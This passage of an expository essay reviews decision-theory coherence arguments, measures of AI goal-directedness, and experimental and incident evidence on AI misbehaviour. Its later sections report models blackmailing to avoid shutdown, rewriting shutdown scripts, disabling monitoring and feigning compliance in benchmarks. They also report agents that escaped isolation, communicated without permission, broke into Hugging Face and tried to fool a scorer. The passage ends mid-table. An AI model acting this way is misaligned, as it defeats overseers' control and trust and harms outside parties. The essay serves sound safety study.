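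Yudkowsky answered that if an agent has no preference between two goods, he could swap them in whichever direction helped him pump money from it. Thornley's rule blocks this too, since the agent can refuse the swap that would complete the loss. Shah offered a theorem showing that an agent nobody can pump for money has no cycle of preferences. Thornley accepted it but pointed out that having no cycles is a much weaker condition than fitting a utility function. They agreed on most of the substance, though Shah thought that Thornley's definition of a coherence theorem was odd and that earlier critics had already made the same point in different words.

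According to Thornley, Gustafsson's money pumps for the other axioms (transitivity, independence and continuity) also assume that the agent's preferences are complete. If an agent can safely have incomplete preferences, those arguments do not apply to it.

An agent with incomplete preferences may still choose consistently. *The shape of incomplete preferences* (Nau, 2006) shows that, without the completeness assumption, a set of utility functions can represent an agent's preferences in place of a single function. In the woman's case, one function might give the egg 10 and the album 8, while another gives the egg 8 and the album 10, with a dollar adding 0.1 in both. Both functions rank the egg plus a dollar above the egg alone, so she definitely prefers it. But they rank the egg and the album in opposite orders, so she has no preference between those two, even if a dollar is added to the egg.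 An AI could likewise have several aims with no fixed rate of exchange between them and still avoid sure losses.

### Whether the gaps would close

Some researchers think that a capable system would not keep such gaps for long. John Wentworth once argued that a market or committee could have incomplete preferences and still be impossible to exploit. Soares changed Wentworth's mind, and *Why Not Subagents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) sets out the new argument.

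In one example, John and David share a pizza and swap it for another only if both agree. John likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy. David likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John refuses any swap to anchovy, and David refuses any swap away from it, so the pair has no preference between anchovy and either of the others.

Suppose that over 100 evenings they get mushroom 40 times, anchovy 30 times and pepperoni 30 times. They could sign a contract in which John lets some mushroom pizzas become anchovy and David lets some anchovy pizzas become pepperoni. If each gives way on ten evenings, anchovy stays at 30, mushroom falls to 30 and pepperoni rises to 40. The net effect is to swap ten mushroom pizzas for ten pepperoni ones, which suits them both. Wentworth and Lorell use chance to decide when each gives way, so that the two concessions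 balance on average. They argue that a system with this kind of gap can always gain by filling it in, and that once it has no more to gain, its choices will fit a utility function.

Wentworth and Lorell present this argument as a sketch and admit several weaknesses. John and David have to expect the same offers, or they may not agree on terms. It is also odd that they ignore the future when they swap pizzas but consider it carefully when they sign the contract. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that the planning could come from a designer or a training process instead.

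Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, rejects their conclusion and gives theorems showing that agents can have incomplete preferences without following dominated strategies. John and David do badly because they always keep what they have unless both prefer the alternative. An agent with incomplete preferences can follow a different rule. The woman with the egg, for instance, can swap it for the album, as long as she doesn't end up with something worse than what she gave up.

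Petersen's answer refutes the claim that gaps in preferences always lead to losses. Defenders can still argue that training is more likely to produce complete preferences because they are simpler. That may be true, but it is a conjecture about training that the risk of exploitation does not support.

The question matters to Thornley because he hopes to use preferential gaps to make AI agents safer. Suppose an agent has a preferential gap between being shut down on Monday and running until Friday. It would not give up even a little to change the outcome, so it would lack the usual reason to protect itself. In a reply to *What do coherence arguments actually prove about agentic behavior?*, he says he thinks researchers overlooked this approach because they believed that capable agents must have complete preferences. If Wentworth and Lorell are right, the agent might come to prefer running until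 Friday.

### Whether capable systems avoid exploitation

The philosopher Adam Bales argued in 2023 that even if breaking any of the axioms exposed an agent to exploitation, capable AI might not obey them all. He began with continuity, for which nobody has found a true money pump. An agent that breaks this axiom might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some disaster, and also pay a penny to avoid a one-in-a-trillion risk. That may be foolish, but the penny buys a lower risk, so the agent has not suffered a guaranteed loss.

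He then pointed out that successful organisations can be exploitable. Suppose the three members of a company's board rank three plans as follows:

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

The board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, each by two votes to one, which is the same cycle as the storage agent's. Many boards still decide by majority vote, even though companies face fierce competition. Presumably the danger from such cycles is small in practice, or majority voting has benefits that outweigh it.

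To run a money pump, someone has to know the agent's preferences, want to exploit them, and control the goods. Few people are in that position, and those who are usually have easier methods, such as lying. Even an agent with perfectly consistent preferences would pay for a nonexistent storage service if it believed the advertisement.

Consistency also has drawbacks. An agent that distinguishes only 50 yes-or-no facts about the world has more than a quadrillion possible situations to consider, so maximising expected utility exactly is usually infeasible. Developers could also put the effort of making an agent's preferences consistent into making it better at spotting fraud instead. Even an AI that wanted to build a better successor might hesitate to remove its own inconsistencies. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a successor without the cycle must lack one of these preferences. That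 successor might pay to replace C with A, which the original AI would regard as a change for the worse.

Bales still expects that making AI more capable will push it somewhat closer to maximising expected utility, especially in situations that it meets often or where someone is likely to exploit it. This forecast seems reasonable, and researchers can test it with experiments on successive models. It is much weaker than the original claim, since a system could be consistent about prices and contracts without having settled preferences about anything else.

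### What the mathematics establishes

The theorem describes what follows if a system has complete and consistent preferences over outcomes. Money pumps give an agent that already cares about outcomes a good reason not to trade in circles. Both arguments assume preferences, so neither can show that an intelligent system must have such preferences.

Shah illustrates this with a world without chance, where an AI could foresee exactly what each action would lead to. Most of the axioms would not apply there, and the main requirement left would be transitivity, which means that if the AI prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. If advanced AI is dangerous, it should be dangerous in that world too. Yet it is hard to believe that we could infer that a machine will seize power just from knowing that its preferences are transitive.

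Some defenders of coherence arguments now accept much of this. One of them, answering the question in *What do coherence arguments actually prove about agentic behavior?*, conceded that none of the classic theorems proves that a powerful agent is a utility maximiser in any meaningful sense. Proving this would require a good definition of a powerful agent. It would also require measuring the agent's success by something we care about for independent reasons, such as money, energy or its effect on distant parts of the world, which would rule out the twitching robot. The same defender knew of no theorems about approximately coherent systems, though approximate coherence is the most we could expect of a real system.

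Even a perfect maximiser may have very limited goals, as chess programs do. Its utility function can also include rules about actions. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will ...*, a later essay on LessWrong, describes a trading agent with such rules. The agent gets a utility of 1 for copying a ruthless trader whenever that trader's choice is legal, and 1 for making no trade whenever it isn't, so it would maximise its utility by obeying the law.

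The essay suggests that the real disagreement is about which kinds of agent are easier to train and which ones companies will want to use. Checking whether a trade made a profit is usually quicker than checking whether it was legal, so an agent that cares only about results may be cheaper to train. One way to get a law-abiding trader would be to train that agent first, then train a second one to copy it except when it breaks the rules. The essay roughly estimates that this would double the cost of training. The method would not work if the first agent were a superintelligence that killed people before anyone could copy it.

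## How to tell whether a system has goals

Researchers cannot determine from the mathematics of choice whether a particular machine has goals, so they have tried to find out by measurement. Many start from Dennett's intentional stance, according to which a system has a goal if we can predict its behaviour well by assuming it has that goal. Experiments can test such predictions, but researchers first have to decide how accurate the predictions must be, and whether a system can have a goal relative to one predictor but not another.

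### Whether the observer matters

Dennett compared the intentional stance with two other ways of predicting what a thing will do. With the physical stance, we work from what the thing is made of and the laws of physics, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. With the design stance, we assume that the thing will work as its makers intended, so we can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. We turn to the intentional stance when the other two would take too much work.

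This account seems to imply that goals exist only because we can't predict behavior from physics alone. The philosopher Robert Nozick raised this objection by imagining Martians who could predict everything people do by tracking particles, without supposing that anybody wanted anything. Dennett replied that these Martians would be missing something real. A stockbroker can order 500 shares of General Motors with countless finger movements and tones of voice, and the market will respond to all of them in the same way. Someone who followed only the particles would not see what these orders had in common. Dennett concluded that we can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but that the facts about how well it works are "perfectly objective".

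### How much better than chance

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) turned Dennett's idea into a numerical measure. In their simplest example, a mouse in the middle of a grid can tell whether a piece of cheese is to its left or right, and moves one way or the other. The mouse's score is how much better we can predict its moves by supposing that it is after the cheese than by tossing a coin.

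Even a mouse that wants cheese may sometimes go the wrong way, so the supposition has to allow for different levels of competence. For each level, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random behaviour that gets the cheese that often, so that they assume nothing else about the mouse. With a single choice, this gives:

probability of an action ∝ exp(β × expected utility)

Here β stands for how reliably the mouse picks the better action. At zero it moves at random, and the higher β is, the more often it goes to the cheese. The researchers use whichever value of β predicts the mouse best. The score is then:

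goal-directedness = average of [ln(predicted probability of the action taken) − ln(1 ÷ number of possible actions)]

If the system makes several decisions, they add up the bracketed amounts before averaging.

Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 90% of the time. If getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1, the best value of β is about 1.1, which gives a move towards the cheese a probability of 0.9.

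- On the 90% of occasions when the mouse goes to the cheese, the logarithm of the predicted probability is ln 0.9, or −0.105.
- On the other 10%, it is ln 0.1, or −2.303.
- The average is 0.9 × (−0.105) + 0.1 × (−2.303), or −0.325.
- A coin toss gives each move a probability of 0.5, so its logarithm is always −0.693.

The difference is 0.37 nats, a nat being the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms.

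| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | Score in nats |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0.69 |

We can read the score as the strength of the evidence for a goal. If the mouse makes 20 such choices and goes to the cheese in 18 of them, the scores add up to about 7.4 nats, so its moves are about 1,570 times more likely if it is after the cheese with 90% reliability than if it moves at random. A mouse that goes to the cheese only 10% of the time also scores 0.37 per choice, since avoiding cheese that consistently is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues suggest giving such scores a minus sign to distinguish avoidance from pursuit.

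They also tried the measure on a small simulated world where an agent has to reach a goal square without being blown off a cliff. As they made the agent's moves more random, its score fell towards zero. Its score for the assigned goal also fell when they enlarged the goal area. The agent still played perfectly, but almost any route now led to success, so succeeding was weak evidence that it was trying.

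### Choosing which outcomes to test

As Shah pointed out, any behaviour fits some utility function if a system's own actions count as outcomes. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by scoring a system only on results that the tester selects, such as who ends up with the cheese. They warn that scoring a language model on the text it produces would not be very informative, because any system without randomness succeeds perfectly at producing its own output.

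The tester therefore has to guess what goals the system might have. If the system strongly pursues a goal that nobody thought to record, its score may be misleadingly low. A low score is a lack of evidence for a goal, which is weaker than evidence that there is no goal.

If we choose the right outcomes, the measure could help distinguish a system's own goals from those it was assigned. Suppose we suspect that a coding agent prefers faster programs, whatever users ask for. We give it many jobs where it can write either a fast program or a readable one, and the user asks for each kind half the time. If the agent always does as it is told, "follows the instruction" scores 0.69 and "prefers speed" scores zero. If it writes the fast program 90% of the time whatever the user wants, "prefers speed" scores 0.37 and "follows the instruction" scores zero. In the second case, the agent would have an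 aim that nobody assigned, at least across these jobs.

MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent can affect a distant outcome only through some earlier state of the world, it will look at least as goal-directed towards the earlier state as towards the distant outcome. An AI with plans for next year should therefore leave signs of them in what it does this week. This is encouraging for people who worry that hidden goals would be detected too late, but testers still have to record the right things in time. The measure also doesn't show whether the agent wants the earlier state for its own sake or only as a means.

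The score also depends on the setting. If the cheese has always been next to a lamp, a mouse that likes cheese and a mouse that likes lamps will each get the same score for cheese as for lamps. To tell the mice apart, someone has to move the lamp. MacDermott and colleagues suggest combining their measure with such changes, as in the test for agents by Kenton and colleagues. They also admit that the calculation may be impossible in practice for large, complicated environments.

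### Unwilling or unable

A mouse with no sense of smell might search hard for the cheese and still score zero. More generally, a system can fail because it isn't pursuing the goal or because it lacks the skill, and its success rate alone does not show which. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two by comparing what a model achieves with what its abilities would allow:

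goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (best result its abilities allow − random result)

A score of 1 means the model makes full use of its abilities, and a score of 0 means it does no better than chance. Suppose two models each have to build the tallest tower they can from two blocks, and choosing blocks at random gives an average height of 15 cm. Each model builds a 17 cm tower. If the first measures well enough to have reached 18 cm, it scores (17 − 15) ÷ (18 − 15), or 0.67. If the second could not have done better than 17 cm, it scores 1.

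It is hard to find out what a model could have done, so Everitt and colleagues split each job into smaller ones and tested those separately. In the tower task, the model could measure a block any number of times, but each reading was approximate, so it had to take several to get a good estimate. The researchers first asked it only to estimate one block's height, and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 attempts by a builder who made the same errors but always chose the two blocks that seemed tallest. In other tasks, the models had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes while the software altered a fifth of their moves at random and interrupted them with passages from Wikipedia.

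The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most did not make full use of their abilities, although the four main tasks involved at most five blocks. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably measure them several times, and then built a poor pair of towers without doing so. The length of the conversation did not explain the decline.

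The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model. Encouragement made only a moderate difference. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement it fell well short of what its abilities allowed.

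Everitt and colleagues also found that a model's abilities were not strongly related to its goal-directedness. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a specified pair of towers, but it did no better than other models when it also had to work out which towers to build. This counts against the idea that competence automatically brings persistence. However, the study tested only eight models in a simplified environment, and developers have since trained models on much longer tasks. The researchers also had to leave out the reasoning models of the time because they kept making up the results of their own actions.

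The models may also have scored low because developers trained them to keep their answers short or finish quickly, which would conflict with measuring every block ten times. The test cannot distinguish a model that pursues its assigned goal weakly from one that is also pursuing something else. Scores may also be too high, because a model that stops early even when measuring is its only job will seem less able than it is, which raises its score.

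### Looking inside a model in a maze

A system may also fail because it has the facts wrong. Someone who walks to the wrong platform is still trying to catch the train. To check for this in a language model, researchers have to find out how the model represents the facts. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) attempted this with GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave it text mazes 7 to 15 squares wide and had it choose one step at a time towards a goal square.

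The model made more mistakes in larger and more crowded mazes. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model was evidently not just following a habit such as moving right. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in 100% of runs.

The researchers then removed the door but left the key, which now had no use. The model still reached the goal 98.9% of the time, but it picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken steps were towards the key. Errors that lean in one direction are more informative than scattered ones because they suggest that something other than the assigned goal is influencing the model. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The instructions explained that the letter K in the maze meant a key, so replacing "key"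 with a meaningless word would be a simple test of this. The result shows how training can introduce an influence that nobody assigned, although one this weak hardly amounts to a goal of the model's own.

The researchers used probes to find out how the model represented the maze. A probe is a small program trained to predict a fact from a network's activations, the numbers the network computes as it runs. Their best probe used activations from just before the model began to reason, and it correctly identified about 70% to 75% of the squares. The resulting map placed the model and the goal within about two squares of their true positions on average, even in the largest mazes, but it often missed walls.

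Arghal and colleagues then worked out the best steps according to this map. About 58% of the model's mistaken steps would have been correct if the map had been accurate. They take this as evidence that in many of its failures the model was still heading for the goal but had a faulty picture of the maze. However, a mistaken step could match a wrong map by luck, since two of the four possible steps are often equally good. Overall, the real maze predicted the model's steps slightly better than the decoded map did (about 87% versus 82.5%).

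The activations also contained information about later steps. After the model reasoned, a probe could predict its next step 66% of the time, compared with 25% for a random guess. Before it reasoned, a probe could predict all of its next five steps 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for random guesses. Random guessing is a low baseline, since a step along a corridor is usually followed by another in the same direction. Even so, the result suggests that the model had a rough plan before it wrote any reasoning.

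Finding a map in the model's activations does not prove that the model uses it. McDermott's complaint about program parts with names like "GOAL" applies here, and one way to address it is to change the supposed goal and see whether the behaviour changes. Arghal and colleagues tried this by replacing some of the model's activations with ones from a maze where the goal, or the model itself, was somewhere else. Changing a single layer at the places where their probes had read the map had no effect. The model's steps changed only when they altered all the layers together, either at the text of the maze or just before the answer. They have therefore not shown that this map guides the model. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* also proposes using interventions to distinguish systems that store and maintain goals from those that only seem to have them.

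### The case that goals are in the eye of the beholder

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether from a system's behavior or from its internals. In their view, a score shows only how well the system fits the model a researcher chose to describe it.

Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples concern the formula. If there is no cheese in the grid, a mouse searching for cheese looks the same as one wandering about, and MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives both a score of zero. That seems right if we treat the score as evidence of a goal, because there is no such evidence in this grid. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves say that problems of this kind would be easy to fix.

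Their objection about how finely to describe a goal is more serious. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or anything that relieves its hunger. It may want to eat the cheese now or keep it for later. All these goals predict the same run across the grid, and we could keep adding details forever.

A defender can answer that many of these goals would lead to different behaviour in other situations. We can test this by feeding the mouse first, swapping the cheddar for cream cheese, or putting the cheese behind glass until tomorrow. The observer chooses the experiments but doesn't control what the mouse does. If two descriptions would predict the same behaviour in every situation we care about, we don't need to choose between them. Dennett accepted that two interpretations might predict a person's behaviour equally well, leaving no fact about which is correct, and he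 thought this would itself be an objective fact about the person.

Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that the standard measures assume a single agent in a world that does not respond to it. When two mice are after the same cheese, each has to guess what the other will do. If one walks away, the other must decide whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. The calculations soon become unmanageable. This limits what researchers can measure, which matters a good deal for AI agents that deal with people and each other. But failing to measure something is not evidence that it is absent, as Rajcic and Søgaard agree.

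They are equally doubtful about looking for goals inside a system. Two systems might pursue the same goal through completely different mechanisms, and a mouse might find cheese by looking for anything yellow, without representing cheese at all. The researchers trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial sorting tasks. They then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned, but it did no better than chance. This result is a reason not to expect each goal to have a universal signature. But sorting points into groups is a weak example of having a goal, and the classifier had to compare the weights of many separately trained networks. Arghal and colleagues had an easier task, because they read the activations of one network as it worked.

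Rajcic and Søgaard would rather watch agents interact in realistic simulations and see whether they persist or respect norms, without first deciding what the agents want. They accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful in practice if researchers state their assumptions. Their argument is a good reason to distrust a bare claim that a model is "70% goal-directed". It has less force against a claim that specifies the outcome, the range of situations and the alternative explanation, because others can repeat the experiment behind it and get a different result if the claim is wrong.

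### Reading the thoughts of current models

Tests of behaviour are also less reliable if a model can tell it is being tested, since it may act differently at other times. Researchers have often relied on the reasoning models write out before they answer. This written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), which describes Anthropic's research on what happens inside models. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

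Anthropic's team used to aim mainly to explain fully how a network works, part by part. By December 2026 it had turned to methods that could help with safety within about 18 months. A team at Google DeepMind had made a similar change a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method, which translates activations into ordinary language. The method uses two copies of a model. One turns activations into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activations are close to the originals, so the description has to carry a lot of information. Anthropic used the method to examine Claude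 Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

This training does not directly reward descriptions for being true, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. Anthropic now uses such tools to monitor deployed models, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard. The tools also describe only what a model represents at one moment in one run. To establish that a model has a goal of its own, researchers would have to find the same aim in many unrelated tasks, then show that the model behaves differently when they remove it.

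## What tests and incidents show about current AI systems

A model with an aim of its own would probably fail in a consistent direction, as the maze-solving model did when it went after keys it didn't need. There would be less reason to suspect an aim if its failures were random. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a model's error is consistent, and whether that share changes as tasks get longer and models get larger.

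### Consistent and random errors

Hägele and colleagues put the same question to a model at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same across attempts, and variance is the part that comes from its answers differing. If a model always picks the same wrong option in a multiple-choice question, its error is all bias, but if its choice changes between attempts, some of the error is variance. The researchers call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence". "Random share" is a clearer name, because the measure is unrelated to the consistency of preferences that money pumps test.

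The researchers tested three reasoning models from 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini) and the open-weight Qwen3 family. The tasks included science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The random share was higher where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder tasks take longer, so difficulty could explain this. To check, they compared different attempts at the same science question or software repair. The longer attempts had a much higher random share than the shorter ones but were about as accurate.

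The effect of model size was less clear. On a test of general knowledge, larger Qwen3 models had a smaller random share on easy questions. On the hardest questions the share stayed level or rose, and the trend was noisy. A rising share doesn't have to mean that a model is becoming much more erratic, as these invented figures show:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Total error | 0.20 | 0.10 |
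| Systematic part | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Random part | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Random share | 25% | 60% |

The larger model has half the total error of the smaller one. Its random error is only slightly higher, but makes up more than twice as large a share of the total because its systematic error is almost three quarters lower.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that a model whose errors are almost all random could still coherently pursue goals against our interests. It gives the example of a model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million. It adds that a rock would count as perfectly coherent by the same measure, and that Hägele and colleagues more or less assume that models don't scheme and hide it. *Another short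 critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments do not settle the conclusion. One difficulty is that a model may reason for a long time because it is already confused, and the confusion would then explain both the long reasoning and the scattered answers.

These objections are strong when applied to goals. A model that always gives the same wrong answer about chemistry probably just has a fact wrong, while a model with a hidden aim could pursue it differently each time. If the agent moving a hospital's records aimed to delay its own replacement, it might stall in one run and damage the files in another. If we scored it only on which records it moved, the two failures would look unrelated. Bias can only be measured against a target that the researchers choose, so the study has the same limitation as other measures of goal-directedness.

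When researchers repeatedly asked Claude Sonnet 4 a question about being disconnected, it responded differently almost every time. This counts against the idea that the models of 2025 were steady optimisers, since we would expect more consistency from a model with a settled wish to keep running.

### Blackmail and shutdown

According to the theory of instrumental convergence, staying in operation would help with almost any goal, so researchers have often looked for resistance to shutdown. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) describes the best-known experiment, by Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic (2025). They gave 16 models from several companies a routine business task and access to a fictional firm's email. In one version, the model discovered that an executive planned to shut it down that day and was having an affair. Several models, including Claude Opus 4, threatened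 to reveal the affair unless the executive called off the shutdown. Telling the models not to blackmail anyone made this less common but did not stop it.

Lynch and colleagues had deliberately removed the gentler options, and they reported no such behaviour in real use. The models also seem to have noticed that the situation was contrived. *SURVAIVAL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the experiment showing that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was being tested. Perhaps believing it was being watched made it behave better, but the experiment did not assign these beliefs at random, so the two groups of runs may also have differed in other ways.

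Anthropic later found that it could train much of this behaviour away. Training on documents about good conduct and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and recent Claude models score at or near zero on the original test. Chin suspects that the underlying motive remains and will appear in other forms. He points to other misconduct that Anthropic found in 2026, such as secretly tampering with code and helping a user commit fraud. But helping with fraud doesn't help keep a model running, so these cases are weak evidence of a single motive.

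In a simpler test, Palisade Research gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that asking for the next one would trigger a script to shut them down. OpenAI's o3 disabled or rewrote the script in 79 of 100 runs. That fell to 7 of 100 when the instructions told it to allow the shutdown. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) mentions Rajamanoharan and Nanda's suggestion that the models were merely caught between conflicting instructions. The drop in o3's interference supports this explanation. However, conflicting instructions cannot fully explain the behaviour of Grok 4, which still interfered about 90% of the time even when told that shutdown took priority over everything else.

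Chin also describes tests that Apollo Research ran on OpenAI's o1 in 2024. When testers strongly instructed o1 to pursue a goal and it found that its overseers had other plans, it tried to disable its monitoring about 5% of the time. Without the strong instructions, the rate fell below 1%. Most of the resistance therefore came from a goal the testers had supplied.

### The 2026 benchmarks

More recent studies use many scenarios instead of a few elaborate ones. Migliarini and colleagues asked 23 models to decide whether an organisation should replace one AI system with another that scored slightly better. Each model judged the same 1,000 cases twice, once as the current system and once as its proposed replacement. For example, the current system might score 80% and the replacement 81%. A model shows self-preservation if its answer as the current system is that one point isn't worth the trouble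 of switching, but it recommends the switch when it is the replacement.

A model that judged only by the scores would almost never do this, but 13 of the 23 models did it more than 40% of the time. The behavior was strongest when the two systems were less than two points apart, which made the choice easier to justify. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did it only 3.5% of the time.

The results give little support to the idea that self-preservation grows with ability. Mistral-Nemo and a version of Grok 4 Fast showed a self-preservation bias at almost the same rate, about 77%, though they scored 35% and 86% on a hard science test. Reasoning also reduced the bias. The rate was 33% for the version of Qwen3-30B that reasons before it answers, compared with 77% for the version that does not. If these models were working out that they should protect themselves, more reasoning ought to have strengthened the bias.

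The design also makes it hard to tell what the models were protecting. The same model argued for the old system and then, when the prompt gave it a different role, for the new one. Its preference changed with the role, so it looks more like part of the role than an aim the model carries from task to task.

Zhang and colleagues studied what agents do as well as what they recommend. In their 142 scenarios, a simulated person asks an agent to make a decision about itself, such as whether to accept a shutdown, report its own error or give up access to a system. In one, an AI research assistant learns that it will be permanently deleted if it stops for a security update, and that nobody is likely to notice if it carries on. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote that it would keep running in the background, and never used the shutdown tool.

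Across 15 models, agents showed self-preservation in 26.4% of runs. In 70% of those, the person did not get the outcome they needed. In 43%, the agent appeared to comply in the conversation, and only the log showed that it had never taken the step it promised or claimed.

The scenarios were built to put pressure on the agents, so the 26.4% figure doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary work. The definition is also broad. An agent counts as delaying if it hands the decision about its own future back to the person, which many people would want it to do.

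The most informative result comes from changing one pressure at a time. When the agent faced restriction instead of deletion and the rest of the scenario stayed the same, the share of runs in which self-preservation blocked the outcome fell from 24% to 12%. We would expect this drop if the models had some aim of staying in existence, but also if they were playing a character who wanted to live, as many characters in human stories do. Zhang and colleagues make no claim about intent.

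Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro showed self-preservation in 64% of runs, and the newer Gemini 4 Argon showed it in 4%. This suggests that training matters more than capability for self-preservation. If self-preservation followed inevitably from competence, the rate should not have fallen like this, unless the newer model was better at recognising the test.

### How good the evidence is

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could help AI escape human control, including self-preservation and strategic deception. Three members of the team independently judged whether each study measured what it was meant to measure, covered the whole property, and had results that would hold outside the laboratory.

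The reviewers rated self-preservation "weakly plausible", which describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability. They gave strategic deception the same rating, based on more studies. None of the 19 studies gave strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour in real use, mostly because the scenarios were artificial. The reviewers also chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking results.

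The review covers systems available up to mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Uuk and colleagues also see a limit that better research may not remove, because the most convincing test of whether an AI would escape human control would be to give it a real opportunity, and no responsible researcher would do that.

### What happens during reinforcement learning

If training for results produces unwanted aims, we might expect signs of them to increase as training goes on. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, looked for such an increase in OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small model whose developers released copies saved at many points in its training. They gave each copy the same 76 prompts, on themes such as evading shutdown, running copies of itself and hiding unwanted behaviour. Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether each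 reply contained the kind of reasoning that instrumental convergence predicts.

| Stage of training | Replies judged instrumental | Share |
|---|---|---|
| After instruction training | 19 | 25% |
| After training on preferred answers | 29 | 38% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 35 | 46% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 17 | 22% |
| End of reinforcement learning | 9 | 12% |

Much of the rise came before reinforcement learning began, and by the end the rate was less than half its level after instruction training. In a preliminary comparison using a larger model in the same family, the rate also fell, from about 36% to 22%. These results are evidence against the claim that reinforcement learning always makes such reasoning more common.

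The peak is the least reliable part of the pattern. At step 200, a second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on only 55% of the replies, compared with the 50% expected if both had judged by coin toss. The two judges agreed on 88% at the end of training. The researchers also cut off every reply at 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). If the later copies reasoned for longer, some of their replies may have been cut off before they reached anything the judge would have counted.

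Alparslan and colleagues tested only what the model wrote and did not test how it used tools. They note that a positive score doesn't show that the model has a corresponding internal goal. The training rewarded answers that a program could check, such as solutions to maths problems, so learning to gain access or resources would have earned the model little reward.

OpenAI found the opposite trend in a training run for a much more capable model. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents in the run increasingly probed their surroundings for ways to cheat and increasingly communicated with one another without permission. That run contributed to the model behind the most serious incident of this kind so far.

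### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent receives a program with a security flaw and has to use that flaw to obtain hidden data. The agents were supposed to work separately and without the internet, but many of them found ways to communicate, reached the internet, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

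Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files to an improvised message board in under a week. About 700 joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

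Many had been given an impossible task. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of its programs cannot be broken into using the intended flaw. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and these accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

Within hours, the agents found a way to work out the right flags without breaking into the programs. They could have passed by submitting these, but some of them had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got the flags. The agents spent days trying to fool this check, which OpenAI's version didn't include. OpenAI says that none of this improved their scores.

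The attack on Hugging Face was part of this effort. METR had an AI model sort the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining in during the busiest hour. An agent could give several reasons.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
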